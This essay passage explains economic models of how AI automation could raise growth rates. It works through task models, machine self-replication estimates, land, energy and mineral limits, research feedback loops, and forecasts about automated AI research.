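Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay about how AI might affect poor countries, uses the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000 a year, the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000 and the employer loses $48,000. The numbers are illustrative, but the gap is so wide that even a robot at the optimistic cost of $3 an hour would be three times as expensive as the worker in Lilongwe.

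The comparison assumes a robot that does the work of one person. A machine that does the work of more than 25 people would pay for itself in Lilongwe even if it cost $50,000 a year, and tractors and combine harvesters can replace far more hand labour than a humanoid robot can.

Prices in Malawi could also fall without any robots in the country, because people there buy goods made elsewhere. Suppose the maize farmer and the miller still hire people at today's wages, but the energy, fertiliser and machines come from countries that have automated all their work. These inputs then account for 16 cents of the bag's price instead of 40, as in the last column of the flour table, and the bag costs 76 cents. This price cut of about a quarter is less than half of the full saving, and it depends on foreign suppliers and importers passing on their lower costs.

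### What happened to the price of light

Light is the best-documented case of an everyday service becoming much cheaper. The economist William Nordhaus estimated how long people had to work to obtain 1,000 lumen-hours of light, which is what a candle gives in about 77 hours or an old 60-watt bulb in 70 minutes. According to Human Progress, a website about living standards, he put the figure at 58 hours in the Stone Age, mostly spent gathering wood for fires, and about five hours in 1800. Today the electricity to run the 60-watt bulb for 70 minutes costs an American household about a cent, which a worker on $30 an hour earns in less than two seconds.

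Better ways of making light account for much of the fall. A whale-wax candle gave 0.1 lumens per watt, the electric bulb of 1883 gave 2.6, and the compact fluorescent lamp of 1992 gave 68. Cheaper labour in candle-making could not have achieved this, because candles would have needed wax even if the labour were free. The flour calculation is limited in the same way because it assumes maize is grown as it is today. Doubling the yield per hectare would halve the land needed for each bag and lower the 38-cent floor. Such changes can take a long time, as the electric bulb arrived more than 80 years after 1800.

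Official price statistics missed most of the fall in the price of light. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) compared his own price of light with a traditional price index for lighting. He found that the traditional index had overstated how much the price had grown since the start of the nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

The mistake comes from tracking the price of a product instead of the price of the service it provides. Suppose lighting a room for an evening costs 10 cents with a candle and 10 cents with a bulb. A statistician who replaces candles with bulbs in the index records no change in price. But the bulb gives about 66 times as much light, so the price of light has fallen by 98%. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives an example where the price paid rises. If travellers switch from ships to aircraft and willingly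 pay twice as much for a faster journey, it makes little sense to record that the cost of travel has doubled.

Real output is adjusted for price changes, so a price index that rises too fast makes output look too low. Nordhaus concluded that real wages and output may have grown significantly faster since the Industrial Revolution than in the official figures. Light is only a small part of what people buy, so the error for the whole economy must be far smaller than 900-fold. Statistics could also understate the gains from AI. If an AI tutor on a phone reached a child whose parents could never have paid for a teacher, there would be no earlier price to compare it with, and the statistics might record almost no gain.

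## Growth when machines can build more machines

A tenfold rise in world output would need far more machines than the world has now. Whether building them would be enough depends on how much of the work still needs people.

### Why extra machines usually add less and less

Suppose a workshop has ten tailors and ten sewing machines. If the owner buys ten more, each tailor can keep one machine set up for denim and another for silk, which saves some time. Ten more after that save hardly any. Economists call this diminishing returns, and they often describe it for a whole economy with the formula

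Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and L is labour. The exponents match the shares of income that capital and labour earn, roughly one third and two thirds. If K doubles while L stays the same, output rises by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. Getting ten times the output from the same number of workers would take a thousand times as much capital.

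Long before that, the cost of replacing worn-out machines would use up everything the economy invests. Take an economy that produces $100 a year with $300 of machines, invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its machines to wear each year. In the first year it invests $20 and loses $15, so its stock grows by $5. As the stock grows, losses grow in proportion, but output, and therefore investment, grows more slowly. Investment and losses become equal at about $460 of machines and $115 of output. After that, output rises only if the economy gets more workers or better technology.

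Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, treats this as the rule of the industrial age, when machines were easy to multiply but workers were not. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce input. If AI and robots could do any work that people do, factories could make labour too, so capital and labour could grow together.

In his 2026 draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham supposes that AI doubles the effective workforce every year. If the stock of other equipment stayed the same, output would rise by 59% a year, since 2^(2/3) is 1.59 (the draft gives the exponent as one third, apparently a slip). The extra output would pay for more equipment, and once both inputs were doubling every year, output would double every year too.

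### Letting machines take over more of the tasks

In practice, machines take over work gradually. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), the technical note behind Coefficient Giving's essay on poor countries, uses a task model to trace the transition between the two states.

Imagine that production needs ten tasks, and that output is the geometric mean of the amounts done: multiply the ten amounts together and take the tenth root. If one amount is zero, output is zero, so nobody can skip a task. Let f be the share of tasks that machines do. Output is highest when firms spread their machines evenly over the machine tasks and their workers evenly over the rest. Each machine task then gets K/f of machines, each human task gets L/(1−f) of labour, and output is

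Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

The exponent on machines is the share of tasks they do. So the more tasks machines take over, the more an extra machine adds:

| Share of tasks done by machines | Output if machines double | Machines needed for ten times the output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3 times | 316 times |
| 60% | 1.5 times | 46 times |
| 90% | 1.9 times | 13 times |
| 100% | 2 times | 10 times |

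As f approaches one, the human part of the formula approaches one as well, and stops mattering. With 100 workers and 1% of tasks left to people, it is (100/0.01)^0.01, or about 1.10. With 0.1% left, it is about 1.01. What remains is Y = K, or more generally

Y = A × K

where A is the output that one unit of machines produces in a year. Economists call this AK growth. Doubling the machines doubles the output, however many there already are, so reinvestment can keep growth going without more workers or better technology. The geometric mean is a forgiving assumption, though. If the tasks make up for one another less easily, the last human ones hold output back much more.

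Automation alone gives a fairly small gain at first. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) starts its simulations from an economy like that of a rich country today, with labour earning 66% of income. In its formula, automating all work overnight raises output by only about 31%, because the economy still has the same machines. Nearly all of the later growth comes from building more machines.

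### Where 18% a year comes from

Once machines can do every task, growth in Korinek and Suh's model settles at

g = (A − ρ − δ) / η

They give the four symbols these values:

- A = 0.5. A dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year.
- δ = 0.10. A tenth of the machines wear out each year.
- ρ = 0.04. People are impatient, and value a benefit 4% less for each year they have to wait for it.
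- η = 2. Extra spending matters less to people as they get richer. At this value, savers want two percentage points of extra return for each percentage point by which their spending will grow.

A dollar of machines earns 40 cents a year after depreciation, a return of 40%. Savers require 4 percentage points of that return to put off spending. Each percentage point of growth requires another two points of return, so the remaining 36 points support growth of 18% a year.

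A numerical example gives the same result. An economy with $100 of machines produces $50 of output a year. The machines' owners invest $28, or 56% of output, and people consume the other $22. Since $10 of machines wear out, the stock rises to $118, and the next year's output is $59. At this rate, the economy doubles in a little over four years and grows tenfold in about 14.

People consume 44% of output in this economy, compared with about 80% today. A tenfold rise in output would therefore raise consumption about 5.5-fold, as long as the owners kept investing at that rate.

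This is a permanent rise in the growth rate. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's survey of growth models, lists it alongside slower growth and growth that keeps accelerating.

Korinek and Suh chose their values from those that economists commonly use, and present the simulations as an illustration. Nobody has measured them in an automated economy, and the result changes a lot when they do:

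| Change to the model | Growth a year | Share of output invested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 56% |
| A dollar of machines produces 30 cents a year | 8% | 60% |
| A dollar of machines produces $1 a year | 43% | 53% |
| Savers want more for waiting (η = 3) | 12% | 44% |
| Savers want less for waiting (η = 1) | 36% | 92% |
| Owners always invest 40% of output | 10% | 40% |
| Owners always invest 25% of output | 2.5% | 25% |

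The last row matters most because it shows that, at today's ordinary investment share, a fully automated economy with these machines would grow no faster than the world does now. Most of the investment would go to replacing worn-out machines. The 18% depends on people choosing to invest more than half of everything they produce.

Latham-Proença uses 18% annual growth as the benchmark for full automation in Coefficient Giving's calculator, and writes that it is neither an empirical estimate nor a precise forecast. Investing 25% of output would produce the same growth if machines wore out at 5% a year and each dollar of machines produced 92 cents of output a year. He has no credible estimate of output per dollar for a stock of machines that includes robots, data centres, power stations, factories and mines.

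High investment also requires high saving. Part of today's saving comes from wages, which automation may reduce. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines alone can pay for further automation. Before that point, rapid automation could reduce the savings that fund it. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it gives no date or level of automation at which breakaway would happen.

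In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu get much faster growth from a similar model. They price an AI worker at about $15,000 of computing, based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain does, and find that growth passes 30% a year if the economy saves more than about 20% of its output. That implies about $1.50 of output a year for each dollar of machines, three times Korinek and Suh's figure. But they leave out the cost of robot bodies and assume that machines hardly wear out. With wear of about 30% a year, the economy would have to save 40% for the same growth. They also say that growth this fast looks unlikely at 2023 prices if the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed.

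### An early version from 2001

Hanson published a model of this kind in 2001, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Growth in the model jumps from 4.3% a year to 45%, fast enough for output to double every 18 months.

His steady growth rate is

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth of general technology (1% a year), h is population growth (1.5%), and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. He has their price halving every two years, which is 34.7% a year. The weights α, β and γ are the importance in production of human labour (0.25), ordinary capital (0.5) and computers (0.02). When computers become able to do people's jobs more cheaply, labour's weight of 0.25 moves over to computers:

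- Before: (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%
- After: (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

The acceleration comes entirely from falling computer prices. Machines that build machines cannot sustain growth by themselves in Hanson's model, because he cautiously assumes that doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. If computer prices stopped falling at the moment of the change, growth afterwards would be 0.01 ÷ 0.23, or 4.3%, the same as before. If they halved every four years instead of every two, growth would be about 25%. Korinek and Suh assume that doubling every input doubles output, so growth in their model can continue without any improvement in technology.

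Hanson also modelled a case in which people keep some jobs. If human labour kept a weight of 0.05, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he ignored wear on machines, and he assumed that firms could build new machines instantly.

### Estimating how fast machines could copy themselves

Binder tries to estimate A from data instead of choosing its value. He starts from the US input-output tables and adds tables of the machines and buildings that each industry holds.

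A made-up economy with one industry shows the method. For each dollar of yearly output, the industry uses up 45 cents of materials and energy, spends 5 cents replacing worn equipment, and needs 90 cents' worth of equipment. That leaves 50 cents. If the owners spend all of it on new equipment, the stock grows by 50 ÷ 90, or 56%, in a year. For many industries the same balance is

x = Ux + Wx + gBx

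where x lists the output of every industry, U holds the supplies they use up, W the replacements for worn equipment, and B the equipment they need per dollar of output. If people consume nothing, there is one highest growth rate g at which all the industries can expand together, and one mix of industries that achieves it. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find them.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), the first in a series of technical posts, gives the full calculation. It covers 398 industries and adds two, one that makes robots and one that sells computing. In this calculation, a robot body costs $30,000, works almost around the clock and replaces about four employees. A $425,000 computer server, including its share of the data centre, does the thinking for more than 100.

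With factories running their present hours, the economy could grow at a continuous rate of 0.56 a year, doubling in about 15 months. Korinek and Suh's economy would grow at 0.40 a year if its owners reinvested everything, since each dollar of machines earns 50 cents a year and loses 10 cents to wear. Their assumption is therefore a little more conservative than the US data suggest. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

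The final estimate allows for poorer ores, a switch to renewable power, and average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. It also assumes factories run much longer hours than today. If nobody consumes anything, output doubles every 9 to 14 months. If people consume a share of output based on standard assumptions about saving, it doubles every 14 to 26 months.

The robot prices are optimistic. A $30,000 robot that does the work of four people costs $7,500 per worker replaced. Agility's Digit, which sells for about $200,000, would cost about $67,000 per worker even if it matched a person's speed for 120 hours a week. But even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time would only lengthen to just over two years at present factory hours. A much bigger assumption is that robots can do all of the work, which is far from true of the humanoids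 in use in 2026.

The doubling times also apply only after the economy has changed its mix of industries, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to grow that fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models this change industry by industry and measures the economy's size by the output of electricity and other utilities. If owners reinvest half of output and construction takes half a year, utility output doubles 4.3 years after full automation and again 2.3 years later. If each later doubling takes about two years, it would reach ten times today's level roughly nine years after full automation.

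The size of the initial investment matters less than one might expect, because the automated part of the economy grows on its own. In a simplified version of the model, investing 13% of output in the automated part doubles the economy in about five years, and investing 0.1% doubles it in about 12 years.

The calculation measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because the prices needed for that would change radically. It also leaves out trade and all new technology. Computer chips may also be a problem. One reader of the first post thought it could be very hard to double the output of advanced chips every year, because the supply chain is complex and slow to expand. The reply was that chips are a small part of all equipment and that firms can make up for long delays by investing more, but that this needed a closer look.

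An economy growing as fast as possible would mostly make machine tools, steel and power stations rather than the food and housing poor households need. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would still double the flow of goods and services to people every 20 months. He expects owners to reinvest at least that much, because a country or company that consumed more would soon fall behind its rivals.

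Binder and Cunningham both think that most economists who forecast modest growth from AI doubt that machines will be able to do everything. They are probably right about many of these economists, which makes full automation the main point in dispute. But their explanation leaves out people who accept full automation and expect land, energy or raw materials to limit growth instead.

### Land and minerals as limits

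Korinek and Suh extend their own model to include a fixed factor, such as land or minerals. If it always earns 10% of income, output is

Y = A × K^0.9 × M^0.1

where M is the fixed factor and the few tasks that people still do are too small to matter. A hundredfold rise in machines then raises output 63-fold (100^0.9). If the fixed factor earns 20%, output rises 40-fold.

Diminishing returns come back, because each new machine has less land or ore to work with. Owners stop adding machines when a dollar's worth earns only 14 cents a year, 10 cents to cover wear and 4 cents to compensate them for waiting. The last column below shows where that happens if machines produce 50 cents per dollar at the start and Korinek and Suh's other values hold.

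| Fixed factor's share of income | Output if machines rise 100-fold | Output when owners stop adding machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 times | No limit |
| 10% | 63 times | About 37,000 times |
| 20% | 40 times | About 67 times |
| 33% | Owners stop before this | About 6 times |

On these assumptions, a tenfold rise in output is possible if the fixed factor earns less than about 29% of income. Growth slows long before it stops. If the fixed factor earns 20% of income, consumption grows by 13% a year at first, but by only about 1% a year once there are a hundred times as many machines.

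This formula assumes that extra machines can make up for missing land fairly well, for example by building upwards or farming under lights. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another, and here it equals one. If it were one half, and the fixed factor earned 10% of income at the start, output after a k-fold rise in machines would be

1 ÷ (0.9/k + 0.1)

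times its starting level. A hundredfold rise in machines would then raise output only 9.2-fold, and no number of machines could raise it more than tenfold. The fixed factor's owners would by then receive 92% of all income.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resources must eventually limit output, but think such limits are unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They note that only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, and that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. This leaves room for output to grow about a hundredfold, even without more efficient use of land or energy. But much of the land that is not built up is farmland or forest, and people may want to keep it that way.

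Copper is the metal most likely to become scarce. The average copper ore mined in 1900 contained about 2% copper, and today's contains about 0.5%. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* estimates that in an economy ten times as large, the poorest ore worth mining would contain about 0.15%, and producing a tonne of copper from it would take 3.3 times as much equipment as it does today. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is far more plentiful. An aluminium cable needs a cross-section 1.6 times as large as a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

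Worsening ores of all kinds would lower the maximum growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Oil is a harder limit, because building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves.

### The energy a tenfold economy would need

The world uses energy at an average rate of about 18 terawatts (TW), or 18 trillion watts, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*. At the same energy use per dollar of output, an economy ten times larger would need about 180 TW. Erdil and Besiroglu use a figure for current energy use about twice as high, which would double that estimate. An electric economy might need less than 180 TW because electric motors and heat pumps waste less energy than engines and boilers, but one that made a lot of steel and machinery might need more.

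Sunlight could supply 180 TW of power. The fourth post estimates that solar panels on all the world's land would produce about 6,000 TW, so supplying 180 TW would take about 3% of that land, or about 4.5 million square kilometres. That is three times the area now built up. The estimate assumes advanced panels that manufacturers do not yet make on a large scale, and today's solar farms would need several times as much land.

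Solar power would also slow growth, because a solar power station takes about 1.6 years to produce as much as went into building it, far longer than a steel mill or a machine-tool factory. In the fourth post's calculations, the fastest possible doubling time is about seven months for an economy running on today's mix of energy and 17 months for one running on today's solar technology.

The post also describes a much lighter solar power system. In about ten days, it would generate as much energy as it took to build, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. Building 180 TW of it would take about 160 million tonnes of copper, a sixth of known reserves, and about 16 million tonnes of iodine, more than twice known reserves. Iodine could come from seawater at a higher cost. The panels would last only a year, so their owners would have to recover and reuse the materials every year.

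## Growth when machines also do the research

In the models described so far, growth comes mostly from building more of the existing kinds of machines. Better ideas are the second source of very fast growth. Once someone makes a discovery, it can raise what all machines and workers produce, and nobody has to make it again. A tractor can plough only one field at a time, but every farmer in the world can plant a better variety of maize in the same season.

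### How research turns into growth

Economists usually describe research with an equation known as the idea production function:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^φ

A is the level of technology, so doubling A doubles what the same machines and workers produce. R is research effort, measured by the number of researchers or the money spent on research. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add, and is below one if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge builds up, and c is a constant.

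In the long run, the ratio λ/φ, which measures the returns to research, matters most. Erdil and Besiroglu use a value of about 0.32 for the US economy, from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, permanently doubling research effort eventually leaves technology 25% higher than it would otherwise have been, since 2^0.32 ≈ 1.25.

US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up, although the number of researchers has risen enormously. Sceptics of explosive growth often cite this record, and the equation accounts for it. In the long run, technology grows at only 0.32 times the rate at which research effort grows. If research effort rises by 4% a year, technology grows by about 1.3% a year. Output per worker grows faster, by about 1.9%, because firms also add machines as workers become more productive. By the time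 technology has doubled at that pace, research effort must be nearly nine times what it was at the start (2^(1/0.32) = 8.7).

So the model predicts steady growth as long as people do the research and the number of researchers rises steadily. Davidson adds that growth may well slow this century, because population growth is slowing and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too. Institutions are another possible explanation for the steady growth so far. Erdil and Besiroglu give some weight to theories in which institutions drive growth, and if those are right, adding researchers would do less to raise growth.

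### When money can buy researchers

An economy cannot use its output to buy more people, but it could buy more AI researchers by building the computers to run them. To see what follows, Erdil and Besiroglu combine the idea equation with a simple formula for output:

Y = A × K^β

K is the stock of machines, and β measures how strongly output responds to K. If β is one, the formula gives AK growth. If machines can do all work, including research, and their owners spend fixed shares of output on new machines and on research, growth speeds up in four steps.

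1. Output doubles, so over time the stock of machines and the research effort double too.
2. Twice as many machines produce twice as much.
3. Twice as much research eventually makes every machine 25% more productive.
4. Output is now 2.5 times as high, so the next round of investment buys 2.5 times as many machines and researchers.

Growth keeps speeding up if λ/φ + β is greater than one. If the sum is less than one, each round adds less than the round before, and growth fades unless the number of people grows. The table applies this condition to six cases, with the returns to research set at 0.32 and a third of income going to machines when people do the production work.

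| Who does the work | Sum of exponents | Output after doubling everything money can buy | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do production and research | 0.33 | 1.3 times | Fades |
| Machines do research only | 0.65 | 1.6 times | Fades |
| Machines do production only | 1.00 | 2.0 times | Steady |
| Machines do both | 1.32 | 2.5 times | Speeds up |
| Machines do both, and land earns 20% of income | 1.12 | 2.2 times | Speeds up |
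| Machines do both, and land earns 40% of income | 0.92 | 1.9 times | Fades |

The second row matters most now because AI is advancing faster in research and office work than in physical work. At these returns, a world with automated laboratories and human farmers, builders and nurses would be richer, but its growth would not take off. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of models. They find that automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research speeds up the change but may not cause it alone.

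The fifth row qualifies the previous section's conclusion that land eventually stops growth. With automated research, new ideas can keep growth going despite the shortage of land, as long as land earns less than about 32% of income and machines can substitute for land fairly well.

Accelerating growth only modestly shortens the time output takes to rise tenfold. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplified version, the growth rate rises by 25% each time output doubles, so each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. If the first takes four years, the next three take about 3.2, 2.6 and 2.0 years. Output rises tenfold in about ten and a half years, compared with 13 if every doubling took four years. This slightly overstates the difference, because technology takes time to respond to research spending.

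After 20 years, though, the doublings have become so short that output in the model is infinite, which economists call a singularity. This cannot happen in a real economy, and Davidson lists it among the main objections to such models. The equations presumably stop applying before then, when energy, land or something else that the model leaves out becomes scarce.

### Extrapolating from ancient output

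For most of history, better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop would explain why annual growth in world output rose from 0.03% around 5000 BCE to 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. From about 1880, families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, which broke the link between output and population. Output growth in the leading economies then stopped speeding up. In Davidson's account, AI could restore the loop by taking the place of the extra people.

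*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fits a growth model with a random element to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the model, the chance that growth speeds up depends on how large the economy already is. Most simulated futures end in an explosion of output, with 2047 as the median year.

There are strong reasons not to treat 2047 as a forecast. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) explains that until 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so growth in world output was mostly growth in population. Ancient output figures, such as those for 3000 BCE, are therefore mostly guesses at the population multiplied by a subsistence income, not measurements. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim, which underlies such extrapolations,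 that growth rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century.

A reply in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* points out that any curve can fit any history if its misses are attributed to random error, so every side of this debate needs to model the errors too. Roodman's paper does, and most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. In a well-calibrated model, only about a fifth would fall there, so the fit is too close. One possible reason is that the old figures are smooth estimates that leave out much of the real variation.

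The model has also done badly on recent data, which are the best data. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, which Davidson wrote while preparing his 2021 report, notes that the model gives a 50% chance of 30% growth by 2043. But the model overpredicts world growth for the past 60 years, and even with data up to 2019, its median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%. Its predictions depend only on the size of the economy, not on how fast the economy has recently grown.

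Researchers made the same mistake in 1960, when they fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it would become infinite in 2026. The curve described the past reasonably well, but people started having fewer children. The population is now about 8 billion, and its growth is slowing. Roodman's extrapolation is useful evidence that growth can speed up when output creates more researchers, but we can't tell from ancient history whether or when AI will have that effect.

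### How likely researchers think explosive growth is

In a 2021 report, Davidson called explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". Besides the feedback loop, he notes that many models designed for the recent period of steady growth also predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers. He also argues that 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another rise in the growth rate, given how much it has changed before. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

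Economists in the survey that Davidson consulted were much more doubtful. Every one of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth of output per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. But the survey gave them only twentieth-century growth rates as background, and did not mention AI or include questions about extreme outcomes. The economists rated their own expertise at about six out of ten. Their answers are evidence of what they expected by default, but little evidence of what they would expect if machines could do all work.

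Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century. In their 2023 review, they weigh three arguments in favour against nine objections, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and people's preference for human-provided goods and services. They consider regulation one of the more serious obstacles, though lasting limits would probably need worldwide coordination. They think many of the other objections fail because nobody has worked out how much they would slow growth. They also warn against putting much confidence in their estimate, since nobody has been able to test the models on an economy like the one they describe.

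These probabilities are personal judgments. The equations show which conditions would produce explosive growth, and the authors then guess how likely those conditions are.

### Two simulations of the whole economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a loop in which investment in computing makes AI more capable, AI automates more work, output rises, and investment increases further. In the model, research improves computer chips and AI software, and ideas get harder to find in both. In the simulations, growth during automation is between 2 and 20 times the recent rate of about 3% a year.

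Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it has automated 50% to 70%. They added three frictions: companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and displaced workers never find other work. Even with these frictions, growth reached 12% a year when 40% of tasks were automated. They conclude that confidence in either extreme is hard to justify.

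The model's near-term forecasts are a good reason for caution. It predicted growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also put the ideal investment in AI in 2025 at $25 trillion, about 50 times the size of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, which was planned to take several years. With the research and investor frictions included, the ideal investment was still 15% of world output. Either investors were passing up an enormous opportunity or the model leaves out something they took into account.

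The simulation leaves out robots and lets software do physical work without any extra equipment, which makes simulated growth too fast. It also leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI and computer chips, such as medicine, materials and farming, which makes simulated growth too slow. According to the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), including that research would often make growth accelerate without limit, which the method used to solve the model cannot handle. Nobody knows which of the two omissions has the larger effect.

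*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a simulation for the US research organisation RAND, compares two scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps human workers and researchers. In Agent World, AI systems can replace both, and the economy can make more of them by building more computers. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

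| | Average growth a year | Median growth a year | Years to a tenfold rise at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 129 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 116 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 41 |

On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and by 2045 its economy is about 3.6 times as large. The median gap is smaller, at 2.6 points, because a few runs with extreme growth pull up the average. In about 2% of runs, Agent World grows slightly more slowly.

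The most important input is how many AI workers a given amount of computing can support, which varies a thousandfold between runs of the model. Sytsma calls this range "highly speculative". The gains also depend heavily on the share of researchers who are AI agents. Economies gain little when that share is 10% to 50%, but grow far faster by 2045 when it is above 90%.

Several modelling choices favour Agent World. The model assumes that AI agents can do any job a person can, including physical work, and that the change causes no disruption. The exponents in the printed research equation also imply that doubling research effort would eventually more than double what the same machines and workers produce, whereas the 0.32 estimate implies a 25% increase. Even with these favourable assumptions, a tenfold rise would take about four decades in the average Agent World. Sytsma presents the two worlds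 as boundaries for what might happen, not as forecasts.

### Automating research on AI itself

Some AI researchers expect the loop to start inside AI companies. If AI systems can improve AI software, the better software can do more research, which improves the software again. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" of this kind in the 1960s.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research that speed one another up. Better chips make computing cheaper, better software gets more work out of each chip, and the resulting AI workers help with both kinds of research as well as with ordinary production. Higher output pays for more chips. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

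In a summary for general readers, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they calculate that explosive growth would need AI to automate only 13% of tasks, if the share were the same in every sector. The simpler model above gives a far higher threshold. With one kind of research and the same share f of tasks automated in production and research, the condition is

0.33 + 0.67f + 0.32f > 1

which needs f to be about 68%. The difference comes largely from chips. Past research on computing hardware has run into diminishing returns much more slowly than other research, so the same spending buys a rapidly growing number of AI workers. Davidson and colleagues find that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production.

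The 13% marks the point at which growth in the model starts to accelerate, and an economy just past that point could take many decades to reach very high growth. The calculation also assumes, like the earlier task model, that plenty of automated work can make up for a shortage of work that only people can do. Without that assumption, growth can still become explosive, but only if machines take over new tasks quickly enough.

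In a second result, output in the model becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated and 5% of tasks elsewhere are automated. Davidson and colleagues present this as a rough illustration that leaves out bottlenecks from human tasks, and they call their overall finding "a statement about possibility". One of them, Korinek, did this research at the University of Virginia but now works at the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which has a large stake in the question.

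*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, gives rough odds that each loop could keep AI progress accelerating on its own: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are for AI progress, and the world economy could grow much more slowly than AI improves.

Part of the loop already exists. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that AI companies report faster research from using their own systems. Lermen (2026) collects forecasts from the companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects a fully automated research system by 2028, and in May Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028. Both are building these systems, and their companies benefit from high expectations.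 *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, finds that observers disagree about whether today's use of AI in research is the beginning of a self-improving loop or only a set of useful tools.

Additional AI researchers may also contribute less than the equations assume. In the idea production function, enough weak researchers can always match a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper's alternative model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it does on those tasks for a given amount of computing. In that model, a million copies of a system that cannot choose a good research question would add little.

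Research also has to divide into pieces that people or machines can work on at the same time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the standard models wrongly assume it can be divided this way without limit. If one discovery depends on the result of another, a thousand extra researchers still have to wait for that result. The article still predicts that automated research will eventually produce a technological explosion.

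Experiments impose a similar limit, because AI research needs computing power to test ideas and data to train on. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that shortages of either could slow progress in software. Money can ease some of these shortages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an economy in which higher output pays for more computing and data, though the speed of this feedback depends on how quickly companies can build data centres and sell what AI produces.

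Outside computing, experiments often take a fixed amount of time. Suppose a new variety of maize takes ten years to develop, two for planning and analysis and eight for field trials in successive seasons. AI that did the planning and analysis instantly would cut the time to eight years. It could shorten the trials by choosing more promising crosses, running more trials side by side or replacing some with simulations, but each remaining trial would still need a growing season.

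## Growth when some human tasks cannot be automated

A weak link is a necessary task that stays slow or costly and so limits output, however cheap the other tasks become. A maize trial that must wait for a growing season is one example. Predictions of explosive growth depend on machines eventually doing every task, or on plenty of one kind of work making up fairly well for a shortage of another. Many economists doubt that either will be true soon. This is the best reason to doubt step 3 of the argument, in which world output rises many times over.

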